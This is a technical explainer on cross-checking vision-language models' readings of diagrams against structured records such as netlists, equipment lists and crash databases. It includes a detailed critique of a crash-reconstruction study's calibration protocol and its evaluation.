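# Cross-checking a vision-language model's reading of a diagram against structured text

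## Why models invent details in diagrams and what a record can check

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a circuit schematic, a flowchart or a food web, a VLM can list the parts, copy the labels and describe what connects to what. It can also report parts, labels and connections that aren't in the diagram. One remedy is to check its answer against independently compiled structured text about the same thing, such as a parts list or a table of connections. Whether this works depends on which mistakes models tend to make and whether the text covers those details.

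*Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?* (Hou, Giledereli et al., 2025) treats a diagram as a graph, meaning a set of entities and a set of relations that each join two entities. An arrow or line usually expresses the relation, though relative position can too. The distinction is useful because models perform very differently on entities and relations.

### From image to text

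A VLM processes a drawing as small patches of the image, not as boxes and lines. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns each patch into a list of numbers. An adapter then converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model writes its answer piece by piece, drawing on the patches, the question and what it has already written, but nothing in this step forces a word to be based on something in the picture.

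Diagrams are especially hard for vision-language models because their meaning can depend on very small marks. A dog in a photograph covers many pixels, but in a diagram, one small arrowhead can determine whether A feeds B or B feeds A, and a dot can determine whether two crossing wires connect. Misreading one digit makes the model report a different component.

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) examined where Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model, holds such information. The researchers drew five lettered shapes joined by coloured arrows and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover facts about each drawing from the model's internal numbers. The probes could recover a node's colour from the image patches around it. Facts about an arrow involve two nodes and the line between them, and the probes had more trouble finding these in any single patch.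 When asked directly, the model named an arrow's colour correctly 80.6% of the time but its direction only 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Yet probes could still recover the direction at better than chance, so the model had encoded information about direction that it failed to use in its answers.

An earlier study, *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (Terashita, Tozaki and colleagues, 2025), places the fault further upstream, in the image encoder. It tested CLIP, an encoder on which many VLMs build. Probes on CLIP's larger version detected whether a given letter appeared in a diagram with 99.9% accuracy, but identified an arrow's direction with only 50.9%. The researchers then trained the encoder further on artificial diagrams in which neither the labels nor the layout indicated where the arrows ran, and accuracy on direction rose to 86.0%. The encoder could therefore learn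 to register arrowheads, but its original training had apparently done little to teach it this. The two studies examined different encoders, so both findings may be correct for the encoders tested. In either case, the VLM produces a fluent sentence that gives the user no sign that information about the arrow was lost.

### Answering from background knowledge

When a model misses an arrow, what it writes is seldom random. Terashita and colleagues show that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, described a diagram correctly when a top-down layout or meaningful labels suggested the links, and failed when the diagram had neither.

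Hou and colleagues tested the same suspicion on a larger scale. For each experiment they generated 1,000 drawings, each with two to nine entities joined by random arrows, and asked nine models available in 2024 multiple-choice questions with four options. When entities were shown as text labels, the models correctly identified which entity was present 87.5% of the time on average, but which pair was connected only 58.9% of the time. On 1,001 real diagrams from ecology, geology and other sciences, the average for relations rose to 68.7% on questions that call for background knowledge, even though these diagrams are busier and should be harder.

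To test whether models guess relations from meaning, researchers redrew the artificial diagrams so that arrows joined only things with related meanings. Recognition of relations rose by 12 points, to 70.9%, while counting them barely improved, from 52.6% to 53.3%. This fits the suspicion that models guess, since a plausible guess helps to choose a connected pair from four options but is of little use for counting arrows. The researchers also showed GPT-4o a marine food web with the arrows removed, then with random arrows. Both times it gave the same answers as for the original, that fish eat krill and that there are six food chains, although the random version had four. This test covered one diagram and two questions, so it shows that GPT-4o can give answers that don't depend on the arrows, but not how often it does so.

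Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *CHIMERA*, tried to measure how much of a model's apparent skill comes from such shortcuts. They collected 7,500 diagrams from Wikipedia, kept 1,500 of them for testing, and ran 15 open models. Their three estimates rest on rather different evidence:

- **Remembered images, about 2%.** Models did slightly better on the original diagrams than on cleaner redrawings of the same content.
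- **Remembered facts, about 5%.** Models scored 80.6% on recognising entities and 85.7% to 87.7% on the supposedly harder questions about relations, knowledge and reasoning.
- **Cues in the wording, about 15%.** Models still beat the 25% chance level on entity questions when the researchers replaced the diagram with a blank image.

The blank-image test is the most convincing, because a correct answer there cannot have come from the picture. The 5% figure is weaker because it compares different questions, and the entity questions may have been harder than their designers thought.

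*Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo, 2026) reports a cleaner test, using pairs of diagrams that differ only in the direction of one arrow. The diagrams are UML class diagrams, which software engineers use to show how kinds of objects in a program relate. In one pair, the first diagram shows Dog inheriting from Animal and the second reverses the arrow. The prompts told the models to disregard outside knowledge. Across eight open models, accuracy was 33 points lower on average when the arrow contradicted common sense, and enlarging the images did not narrow the gap. Difficulty seeing the arrows does not fully explain the drop, because it was also 33 points among the four open models that could read arrows between meaningless letters.

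OpenAI's models did much better. GPT-5.4 Mini lost 10 points, and GPT-5.4 lost nothing (90.7% before, 91.1% after). But when the drawing had a third class and every arrow was reversed, GPT-5.4 fell to 86.1% and GPT-5.4 Mini to 65.4%. So stronger models rely less on background knowledge, but some of that reliance returns when the diagram is slightly more complex.

### How well recent models read diagrams

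In the broadest recent comparison, *Knossos and Ariadne*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every node and connection in 1,200 computer-generated diagrams from six domains. They scored the answers by F1, which falls when a model misses items or adds items that are not there. GPT-5.6 scored 96.8 out of 100 on nodes and 81.1 on connections, while Claude Opus 5 scored 97.4 and 70.4. GPT-4o scored 41.2 on connections, so models have improved a lot in about two years.

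The remaining errors depend heavily on the drawing. GPT-5.6 scored 94.4 on simple diagrams and 76.8 on difficult ones, where lines are denser and cross more often. Its score was almost the same whether the connections had one-way or two-way arrows. Arrow direction was the major weakness of the smaller models, but the main problem now seems to be following a line among many others. *EdgeFlow* (2026), a study of flowcharts in industrial engineering, reports a related error from earlier benchmarks, in which models invented connections because two labels were close together, even though the lines and arrowheads showed something else.

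Models read clean drawings even more accurately. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, found that most of the Gemini models tested transcribe small grid drawings exactly but then make mistakes when counting. Given one upright view of large grids, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 2.8% of the horizontal lines and 0.8% of the vertical ones. At those rates, it would miss two or three connections in a drawing with 150 lines.

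Results differ on real engineering drawings. For *OmniSch*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,854 schematics of printed circuit boards, averaging 59 component symbols each. They asked models to convert each image into a netlist, which lists the groups of component pins that are wired together. Each group is called a net. The last column below measures how much the reported graph overlaps with the true one.

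| | Symbols (F1) | Pins (F1) | Nets (F1) | Whole graph (overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.8 | 51.6 | 19.9 | 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.6 | 55.1 | 17.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0 | 69.3 | 27.1 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 55.8 | 51.6 | 42.4 | 11.8 |
| Human engineers | 96.7 | 95.3 | 98.7 | 87.0 |

The paper's running text gives the best model's net score as 27.4, but its results table lists 42.4 for Qwen3.5-122B. At low resolution, GPT-5.2's net score dropped from 19.9 to 6.1. When the text was removed from the schematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported more symbols, including more of the real ones and more that did not exist. These models are older than those in the Knossos test, so the comparison should not carry too much weight. Still, a gap of more than 50 points between models and human engineers on nets is a reason to check a model's reading of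 a real schematic.

A question can also prompt a model to invent details. Someone who asks what the second pump does may well get an answer even if the diagram has only one pump. *CHARTHAL* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,062 questions about scientific charts, more than three quarters of them unanswerable by design because they ask about something irrelevant to the chart, absent from it or contradicted by it. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, avoided invention on 70.7% of the ordinary questions but on only 19.5% of those with a false premise. Because its overall score of 34.5% depends on this mix of questions, it does not estimate how often the model errs in everyday use.

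### Four kinds of invented detail

An invented detail is one that a model presents as read from the diagram but that the diagram does not show. Researchers also call it a hallucination or a confabulation. For example, a simple plant drawing might show one line from tank T-100 to pump P-101 and another from P-101 to vessel V-201, with arrowheads marking the direction of flow and no text except the three tags.

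| Kind | Invented claim | Why it is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Part | "A standby pump, P-102, sits beside P-101." | Plants often install pumps in pairs. |
| Attribute | "P-101 is a centrifugal pump." | Many pumps are. |
| Connection | "A return line runs from V-201 to T-100." | Many processes recirculate liquid. |
| Event | "P-101 starts when the level in T-100 rises." | Many control systems work this way. |

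Each of these claims could be true of the plant, so even an engineer would find it hard to recognize them as invented by reading the model's answer. This is why the check uses a second source.

### What a record can and cannot catch

A *record* is structured text, made independently of the model, about what the diagram depicts. It may be a table, a netlist, a plant data file or a coded report. A *reading* is the model's description of what the diagram shows, and a *claim* is one checkable statement from a reading, such as "pump P-101 feeds vessel V-201".

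Suppose the record for the small plant is a complete equipment list that gives each item's tag, its type, and what it feeds. The entry for V-201 shows that it feeds nothing, so the invented return line produces a *conflict*, meaning that the reading and the record give incompatible values for the same item. The standby pump, P-102, also produces a conflict, but only because the list is complete. If the list might leave out spare equipment, the absence of P-102 would not show that the reading is wrong.

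The list can't catch the other two inventions because it describes P-101 only as a "pump", without giving the type, and has no column for control logic. Pump type and control logic are *silent fields* here, details that the diagram may show but the record doesn't include. Even a record with no errors can therefore miss inventions, two of the four in this example, because it can only check claims about details it contains.

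The comparison also works in the other direction. An entry with no matching claim may point to a part that the model overlooked, and a well-supported claim that contradicts an entry may point to a mistake in the record. Using the record to correct the reading, and the reading to question the record, is called *bidirectional calibration*. The term comes from a protocol for reconstructing road crashes and is unrelated to the more common meaning of calibration in machine learning, where a model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

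### Faithful to the diagram, true of the thing

A reading of a diagram can be correct in two senses. Chi and colleagues borrow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between a sign, here the diagram, and its object, the real thing it represents. A reading is *faithful* if it matches the diagram and *true* if it matches the object. Definitions of hallucination differ on this point. Wang and colleagues note that for language models the word covers text that is absent from the input or factually wrong, while for VLMs it mainly refers to inconsistency with the image.

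The UML test includes a drawing with an inheritance arrow running from Mammal to Elephant, which makes Elephant the parent class. A model that answers that elephants are a kind of mammal has misreported the drawing, even though the answer is true of real animals. Checking the answer against a zoological table wouldn't catch the error, because the table also classifies elephants as mammals.

The same thing can happen with the pump. Suppose that engineers rerouted the pipe last year so that P-101 now feeds V-202, and they updated the equipment list but not the drawing. The model reads the drawing correctly and reports V-201. If the record then overrides that reading, the result matches the plant but not the diagram, and anyone who presents "V-202" as read from the drawing has introduced an invented detail. The override may help an operator who is about to open a valve, but it hides the discrepancy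 from someone auditing the drawings. Keeping both values, each with its source, meets both needs.

How often a record disagrees with the diagram depends on where the record came from. OmniSch takes its reference data from the design files that also generate its images, so correcting a reading against such a file brings it closer to the diagram but doesn't show whether anyone built the board that way. Correcting a reading against an inspector's list of installed equipment brings it closer to what was installed, though the diagram may show something different.

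## A worked case: crash diagrams checked against crash records

Crash investigators often produce both a drawing of the scene and a coded file about the same event, which a cross-check can compare. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis*, built a system that uses both to reconstruct the seconds before a rear-end crash. The term bidirectional calibration comes from their protocol. In the first stage, a VLM reads the diagram together with the coded file and writes an account of the crash. In the second, a language model uses that account to find the matching data from the cars' onboard recorders.

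### Where the diagrams and records come from

The cases come from the Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS), a database run by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA's official description, *Crash Investigation Sampling System*, staff select police crash reports at random from 57 sites, and a crash qualifies only if at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Technicians then document skid marks, fluid spills and struck objects at the scene, measure the vehicle damage, interview the victims and review their medical records.

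The results go into coded tables, a written narrative and a scene diagram. The diagram shows the vehicles' positions and the shape of the road, with a scale and reference distances. Investigators draw it from field measurements and interviews.

Investigators made the coded file without the model, so it counts as a record in the sense used here. But it isn't independent of the diagram. An investigator who misunderstood the order of two impacts could make the same mistake in both, and comparing them would not reveal it.

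Xu and colleagues used 277 cases of one crash type, lead vehicle deceleration, in which a driver runs into the back of a vehicle that is slowing down. The results therefore don't cover side impacts, head-on crashes or pile-ups. In every case, at least one vehicle had usable recorder data.

### Preparing the text and choosing a model

A table of codes and numbers is easy to misread without context. The first step of the protocol therefore uses fixed rules to turn the tables into structured sentences and headings, and to attach each value to a particular vehicle or collision. For one three-car crash, number 32548 in the database, the text gives each vehicle's class and main area of damage, then lists the collisions in order. For each vehicle, it also gives the speed limit, lanes and traffic control, and what the vehicle was doing before the crash.

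The researchers expected this context to reduce hallucination, but they report no comparison with the raw tables. The text for case 32548 leaves out much of what a scene diagram usually shows, including coordinates, distances and final resting positions.

The researchers kept the diagrams as images and tried several models on them, including GPT-4o, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini Pro. The CISS diagrams are PDF files that often contain logos, tables, compass markers and reference labels, and most of the models copied this visible text instead of working out where the vehicles were. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 extracted the spatial information more consistently, so the researchers chose it in July 2025. They give no scores for this comparison, so it is unclear how often Claude 3.7 misread a diagram or invented something in it.

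### Two-way comparison, one-way rule

Claude receives the diagram, the converted text and all its instructions in a single prompt. The prompt casts it as a crash analyst with 20 years of experience and sets out four steps:

1. Visual analysis: find the vehicle identifiers, the vehicles' movements and the likely collision points, and ignore the clutter.
2. Interpretation: confirm which vehicles took part and where they were in relation to one another.
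3. Collision analysis: put the events in order, concentrating on the first collision.
4. Calibration: compare the reconstruction with the crash records and revise it where they disagree.

These steps are only instructions, and the model may not follow them in order. No separate program extracts the claims from the model's reading and compares them with the record. The model also has the text available while it looks at the diagram, so if it reports that Vehicle 3 hit Vehicle 2, that statement may come from the diagram, the text or both. A model that takes the statement from the text but presents it as seen in the diagram is *copying*, and a reader can't detect this from the final report.

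When the diagram and the text conflict, the prompt instructs the model to follow the text, even though the method is called bidirectional calibration. The diagram can add details that the text doesn't mention, but it can't override an entry, however clear the drawing is.

The researchers justify this rule by saying it reduces the effect of clutter and visual ambiguity. That is plausible for a 2025 model reading crowded PDFs. But whether the rule helps depends on how often the model misreads the diagram and how often the text is wrong, and the researchers measured neither.

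The required output contains the damage to each vehicle, a chronological account of the collisions and a provisional identification of the first collision. It doesn't list conflicts, so a reader can't easily check afterwards what calibration changed.

### Matching the account to the recorder data

An event data recorder (EDR) in a car saves speed, pedal positions and other measurements when something such as a sudden deceleration triggers it. It typically keeps the last 5 to 10 seconds before the trigger. A crash with several impacts can leave several overlapping records, and the device may also hold records of unrelated events. Anyone who wants to know how a driver behaved before the first impact has to pick the right record.

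In the second stage, a reasoning model receives Claude's report, the recorder data converted to text, and the database's own labels linking each recorder file to a collision. It must name the striking and struck vehicles and, for each, the recorder file closest to the first collision. The researchers ran this stage with DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which was given the diagram.

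The prompt for this stage contains five rules, which the researchers call reasoning anchors. The model must interpret the reconstruction before it turns to the recorder data. It must discard files that the database marks as unrelated or that contain no data. If a vehicle has no files, the model must write "No Record" instead of making up a file number. It must treat time zero as the trigger, which may not be the exact moment of impact. If several files belong to one collision, it must compare their timing and the vehicle's motion.

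### Case 32548

Case 32548 shows why that last rule matters. On a dark evening near an intersection, a Honda (Vehicle 3) rear-ended a slowing Toyota (Vehicle 2), which then collided with an oncoming Hyundai (Vehicle 1). The paper dates this crash to January 2023, although it gives 2017 to 2022 as the period its cases cover.

The Honda had one recorder file, but the Toyota had six:

| Toyota's file | Database label | Recorded motion |
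|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 4 | Second collision | Slows from 37 to 2 km/h, then jumps to 31 km/h |
| 2 | First collision | Identical to files 1, 3 and 4 |
| 5 | First collision | Slows steadily from 24 to about 3 km/h |
| 6 | Unrelated to this crash | Not considered |

A braking car that is hit from behind should still be slowing when the impact triggers the recorder. File 5 fits that description. In file 2, the Toyota's speed rises from 2 to 26 km/h in half a second, an acceleration of about 13 metres per second squared. That is more than an ordinary car's engine can produce, and the accelerator pedal was not down when the jump began. The Honda's impact probably caused it. So file 2 seems to contain the first collision partway through and to end at the second, which would make its label wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that the recorder may have triggered unreliably during multiple impacts,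 or that someone mixed up the event numbers when coding the data.

In the main evaluation, all three models chose file 5 every time. One of the published explanations rejects file 2 because its jump in speed fits a car already being pushed towards the Hyundai. The system therefore overrode a database label.

This achievement is smaller than it may sound. The database also linked file 5 to the first collision, so the models had to choose between two files with the same label rather than reject the only candidate. The evidence against the label came from the recorder data, which is also text. In case 32548, the models therefore used one record to correct another. They did not use a diagram reading to correct a record, which the first stage's priority rule blocks.

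Other label errors would be harder to fix. Under the anchors, the model must discard any file marked as unrelated, as it did with file 6. If the database had mistakenly put that label on file 5, a model following the rules would have discarded the best evidence.

The speeds in the two files are also hard to reconcile. In file 2, the sudden jump begins between 1.6 and 1.1 seconds before the end, so the 37 km/h reading comes from roughly 3 to 3.5 seconds before the first impact. In the last 4.9 seconds of file 5, the same car goes no faster than 24 km/h. The files can't both be right about the same approach. The paper's summary of the crash uses the 37 km/h figure. File 5 remains the better choice because it ends while the car is still slowing, but there is some doubt about its data.

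The case also shows how the one-way rule could introduce an error. In the researchers' summary, the Toyota rotated after the first impact and its right side hit the Hyundai, but the database codes the same collision as front against front. If the diagram shows a side impact and the model reads it correctly, the priority rule requires the model to replace that reading with the coded version. The evaluation would not count this as an error because it doesn't check which side of the Toyota was hit.

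### What the perfect score measures

The researchers ran the whole system five times on each of the 277 cases with each of the three second-stage models, for a total of 4,155 trials. Every trial passed, which required both vehicle roles and both recorder files to be correct.

Most of the cases were easy to get right. In 238 of them, which the researchers call simple, each collision corresponded to exactly one recorder file. The other 39 were complicated because a single collision had several files. Two researchers with more than three years' experience in traffic safety, but no formal training in crash reconstruction, also each judged these 39 cases. They were right in 72 of 78 judgments, or 92.3%. They identified every vehicle role correctly, and all their mistakes were in choosing recorder files. They took about six and a half minutes per case, while the system took less than a minute.

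The perfect score shows that the system did this particular job consistently. It is weak evidence of how well the system read the diagrams, because the text alone may be enough to produce all four answers. In case 32548, the text lists the first collision as contact between Vehicle 2's back and Vehicle 3's front, which identifies the struck and striking vehicles. In simple cases, the database's label also identifies the recorder file. A system that ignored the diagram could plausibly get full marks on these cases, which account for 3,570 of the 4,155 trials.

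Each trial included a new run of the first stage, so the evaluation also produced 4,155 accounts based partly on a diagram. A rater could have counted invented details in these accounts by checking each claim about a lane, a position or a direction of travel against the drawing. Xu and colleagues report no such count, and an account with an invented lane or a misplaced car would still pass if the four final answers were correct.

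Some reference answers may also not be independent of the system's. For the simple cases, a script compared the system's output with the database. For the complicated ones, the two researchers worked separately, then went back to the evidence and agreed on an answer. Another language model, which the paper calls GPT-o1, flagged possible conflicts and overlooked evidence for them to recheck. It was not part of the system under test and did not make the final decisions, but it influenced which judgments the researchers reconsidered. If language models tend to rely on the same recorder files, its suggestions could have moved the reference answers closer to the system's.

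The human score is also not fully independent, because it compares each researcher's first answer with the consensus that the same two people later reached. The six errors are first answers that differed from that consensus, so they don't measure how either researcher would do against an outside expert. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no certified reconstruction experts and recommend using expert answers in future work.

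### How much zero errors can rule out

The 4,155 trials make the evidence look stronger than it is. Running the system on the same crash 15 times shows whether its answers for that crash are stable. It adds little information about how often the system will fail on new crashes, because all 15 runs use the same diagram, text and recorder data. The number of different crashes matters more for that estimate.

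Suppose that the system would fail on a proportion *p* of all complicated cases, and that the 39 tested cases are a random sample of them. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 39 times. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁹ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/39) ≈ 0.074

A true failure rate of up to about 7% is therefore compatible with the result. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of cases, gives a similar answer of 7.7%. The limit depends heavily on what one counts:

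| Unit counted | Number with no errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trials, treated as independent | 4,155 | 0.07% |
| All cases | 277 | 1.1% |
| Complicated cases | 39 | 7.4% |

The first row is misleading for the reason just given. The second is reasonable for a similar mixture of cases, with about six simple ones for every complicated one. The third is the most relevant for using the system where people make mistakes. All three rows concern vehicle roles and recorder files, so none sets an upper limit on the rate of invented details in the diagram reading.

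The 7% limit also depends on the reference answers being correct and the sample being random. If the cases were easier than usual, or the consensus was wrong in some of them, the true rate could be higher.

### The missing comparison

The study includes an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what that part contributes, but it removes only the five anchors in the second stage. For each of the 39 complicated cases, the researchers picked one first-stage report at random and kept it fixed. Each of the three models then answered ten times with the anchors and ten times without them. Accuracy was 99.7% with the anchors and 96.5% without. However, the paper's case-by-case table implies at least 44 failures in the 1,170 trials without anchors, which would make accuracy in those trials 96.2% at most.

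The anchors made a large difference in a few cases. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the wrong file for the Toyota in all ten trials of case 32548, while DeepSeek-R1 got it wrong once and Grok 3 Mini never did. But 34 of the 39 cases produced no errors with or without the anchors. This weakens the researchers' argument that agreement between the three models shows the performance is due to the prompt rather than the models' own ability. The models would also agree if most of the cases were easy for all of them.

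The ablation also shows that the complete system can fail on its own test cases. With the anchors in place, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini each chose the wrong file for the striking vehicle in two of ten trials of case 31925. Neither model had made an error on this case in the main evaluation, where each ran five times. That difference may be due to luck, since two models that each fail 20% of the time would still produce ten clean runs about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). Alternatively, the first-stage report chosen for the ablation may have made the case harder. Counting case 31925 as a failure gives one failure in 39 cases and raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from about 7% to about 12%.

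None of this shows whether calibration, which compares the diagram with the text, made the first-stage report more accurate, because that report stayed the same throughout the ablation. The abstract of the journal version, *Advanced Tool for Traffic Crash Analysis* (Xu, Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), describes the same ablation and gives the same two percentages. A direct test would run Claude on the same diagrams and text with and without the calibration instruction, then count the invented details in both sets of reports. It would also need a version without the text, to show what the model can read from the diagram alone.

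*TRACER* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, tests a checking step in a related system. A language model proposes the path and speed of each vehicle before a crash. A checker, part language model and part ordinary calculation, then compares the proposal with the crash report, the road layout and basic physics. A refiner repairs the problems the checker finds.

On 1,000 US crashes, removing TRACER's checker and refiner together increased the average error in vehicle position from 4.54 to 4.84 metres and reduced the share of cases with the correct contact surfaces from 57.1% to 53.9%. Removing its memory of similar crashes raised the position error more, to 6.09 metres. Guan and colleagues' results are some evidence that checking a draft against case data and then repairing it improves a reconstruction. But TRACER receives the road layout as data and never reads a diagram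 image, so its errors are not the kind that bidirectional calibration is meant to catch.

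## Preparing the record and finding out how often it is wrong

Anyone who lets the text override the diagram, as the crash study did, needs to know how often the text is wrong. Checking a sample by hand gives an estimate. But first the text must be suitable as a check, which means that it was produced independently of the model's reading, it names the same items as the diagram, and the user knows which fields it covers.

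### Text that only looks independent

A parts list extracted from the diagram is a second reading of the same image, even if it is formatted as a table, so it can repeat the first reading's errors. If a VLM reads the tag P-108 as P-103 because the scan is blurred, a second VLM that lists the parts from that scan may well make the same mistake. The two readings will then match on a pump that doesn't exist.

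Specialised software is a partial exception. *Netlistify* (Huang, Chen and colleagues) describes a tool that uses one neural network to find the symbols in a circuit schematic, a second to determine their orientation and a third to trace the wires. On 61 textbook circuits, its F1 score for connections was 93.6, compared with 40.0 for GPT-4o. Because the tool works differently from a VLM, its netlist could expose some of a VLM's mistakes. But its score fell to 77 and 78 on two sets of computer-generated circuits, and neither the tool nor a VLM can recover a wire missing from the scan.

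The same problem arises when one model checks another's text. In *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026), AI agents designed an ammonia plant as a set of linked files, and other agents reviewed the work. They found real engineering defects, but Schweidtmann doesn't count the reviewers as independent because they ran on the same model as the designers.

The safest record is usually source-derived structure, which is text taken from the file or data behind the diagram. A model's misreading can't affect it, but it repeats any mistake the designer made. Police crash reports can share the weakness of the crash study's files, because the officer who writes the narrative may also fill in the coded fields (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026, *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*).

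### Four forms of record

The simplest form is a table of coded fields. These entries describe two of the cars in case 32548, the three-car crash discussed earlier, after Xu and colleagues had converted the codes to words:

| Field | Toyota (Vehicle 2) | Honda (Vehicle 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Small passenger car | Unknown vehicle type |
| Damaged side | Front | Front |
| Movement before the crash | Decelerating | Going straight |
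| Traffic control | None present | None present |

"None present" states that something is absent, so it contradicts a reading that includes a traffic light. "Unknown vehicle type" gives no information about the Honda's type, so it contradicts nothing. The Toyota's damage entry holds only one value, "front", although the same file records that the Honda hit the Toyota from behind. A checker that treated "front" as the complete answer would reject a correct claim about damage at the back.

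A netlist describes a circuit with one component per line. These three lines come from Huang and colleagues' example, a voltage follower, which is a circuit whose output voltage copies its input:

```
M2 net1 net4 net2 net2 nmos4
Cb net4 gnd c
Cout net1 gnd c
```

The first word on each line names the component, and the last gives its type. The words in between list the nets its pins connect to. The transistor M2 and the capacitor Cout are wired together because each has a pin on net1. M2 also shares net4 with the capacitor Cb. The netlist doesn't show where any part sits on the page, and names such as "net4" may not appear in the drawing. A checker should therefore test whether two pins share a net and ignore the net's name in the reading.

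Chemical plants use piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs), which show equipment, pipes, valves and instruments. DEXPI is a vendor-neutral file format for them. Alimin, Schulze Balhorn and colleagues (2025), in *Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)*, turned a sample DEXPI file into a graph. Each node is a component with labels and properties. Pump P4712, for instance, has the labels "equipment" and "reciprocating pump", and its properties give its specifications. Some relations link a component to its parts, such as the pump's two nozzles. Others describe what the components do to one another:

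```
pump      -- send_to -->      heat exchanger
tank      -- measured_by -->  temperature sensor
```

The sample sheet shows only one tank, two pumps and two heat exchangers, yet the graph had 212 nodes and 405 relations and took up about 67,000 tokens (word fragments) as input to a language model. The researchers cut it to 53 nodes, 57 relations and 9,000 tokens by removing internal parts and minor properties. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then described the whole process correctly from inlet to outlet, whereas with the full graph it went wrong halfway. This was one question about one sheet, so it is weak evidence that shorter records work better. A drawback of shortening is that any removed field becomes a silent field.

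Information about one component can also be stored under another. The DEXPI sample lists a valve's fail-safe action (what the valve does when power or air pressure is lost) under the actuator that moves it. A program that checked only the valve's own entry would wrongly treat the action as unrecorded. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) reports that pyDEXPI, the software used to produce the graph, also exports tables and JSON, so users who prefer another layout can convert the file.

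The fourth form is a small domain-specific language, a formal notation for one subject. ChemE-as-Code comes close to this. It keeps its P&IDs in DEXPI and most other data in YAML, a plain text format, and a program checks each YAML file against a schema that defines the permitted fields and units. In a simplified notation of this kind, the pump from the first example might look like this:

```
pump P-101
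  from: T-100
  to: V-201
  design_pressure: 6 bar
```

A program can reject the entry if the unit is missing or if no vessel V-201 exists. But it will accept an entry that lists the wrong destination vessel for the flow, as long as that vessel exists.

### Preparing the record

The first step is to make names and units match. "P101" and "Pump 101" may both mean P-101, and a 4-inch pipe is the same size as one marked DN 100. The record may also use some numbers as codes. In the crash recorder data, a steering angle of 99996 means the reading is invalid, so Xu and colleagues replaced it with a blank.

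Matching field names don't help if people fill in a field differently. Officers in Kentucky sometimes coded a car's direction of travel before a turn and sometimes after it, according to the Kentucky Transportation Center's *Pilot Study on Improving Crash Data Accuracy in Kentucky through University Collaboration* (2024). A diagram reading could then conflict with the code even though both were right.

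The next step is to list which fields the record covers and which it doesn't, and to separate "none", "unknown" and blank. The written instructions for filling in the record often settle this. For example, *Estimating Uncoded Crash Factors with Tabular Foundation and System One Models* (2026) notes that Texas instructs police to put the results of portable breath tests only in the narrative. A blank alcohol field there therefore doesn't show that nobody took a breath test.

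The diagram and the record also need a date and revision number. Schweidtmann gives the example of two changes made in parallel. One renames pump P-301A to P-303A in the equipment list, while the other adds a pipe to P-301A on the drawing. Each is consistent on its own, but together they leave a pump on the drawing that isn't in the list. A user who didn't know the revisions might conclude that the model had invented it.

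Finally, each value should have a note of who entered it and how. ChemE-as-Code marks values as given, assumed or calculated, and adds the source, reason or tool. This matters because some fields contain judgments rather than measurements. The Texas instructions treat the factors that contributed to a crash as the investigator's opinion, whereas a speed limit can come straight from a road database. Kentucky's advisory committee on crash data recommended filling in such road fields automatically and flagging every value an officer overrides.

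### How errors vary between fields

The mislabelled recorder file in case 32548 was one error in one field. Some fields are wrong far more often than others, and often in one direction. Research reviewed in *Estimating Uncoded Crash Factors* found that police reports seldom missed a seat belt that someone had worn, but often recorded one when crash investigators concluded that none had been worn. Police assessments of alcohol and drugs missed many people with positive blood tests. Whole entries can also be missing. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) cites comparisons with hospital records that found injured people missing from police files.

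The Kentucky study shows how widely disagreement rates can vary between fields in one database. Trained student reviewers read about 8,000 crash narratives from 2020 and answered questions about each. They couldn't see the officer's codes, apart from the manner of collision, so the codes were unlikely to influence their answers. Where the narrative gave enough information to judge, their answers differed from the officer's code in 1.4% of cases on whether the crash was on a ramp, 22% on whether it was at an intersection, 35% on distracted driving, and more than half on aggressive driving.

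These figures measure disagreement, which can have causes other than an error in the code. Bharati and colleagues, who compared language models' coding of narratives with official codes, note that the reader may have made a mistake, someone may have matched the narrative to the wrong crash, or the narrative may lack the necessary detail. The figure for distracted driving also covers only the roughly 7% of narratives that mention distraction, so it doesn't describe the whole database.

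### Using diagrams to find wrong crash locations

A crash report often gives the location several times, so the versions can be checked against each other. *A Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Framework for Intelligent Geospatial Data Validation and Correction* (Skaug and Nojoumian, 2025) does this with 5,000 crash reports from Ohio, about 1,000 at each of five severity levels. The reports carry two sets of coordinates, one from the state transportation department and one from the police. They also name a reference point, such as an intersection or milepost, and may include a narrative and a diagram.

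A multimodal model extracted road names from the narrative and the diagram. The system then scored each report on four checks:

| Check | Points |
|---|---|
| The two sets of coordinates are less than 50 metres apart | 0.7 |
| The coordinates lie in the reported county | 0.2 |
| The narrative and the diagram match | 0.5 |
| The reference point is within 800 metres of the coordinates | 0.5 |

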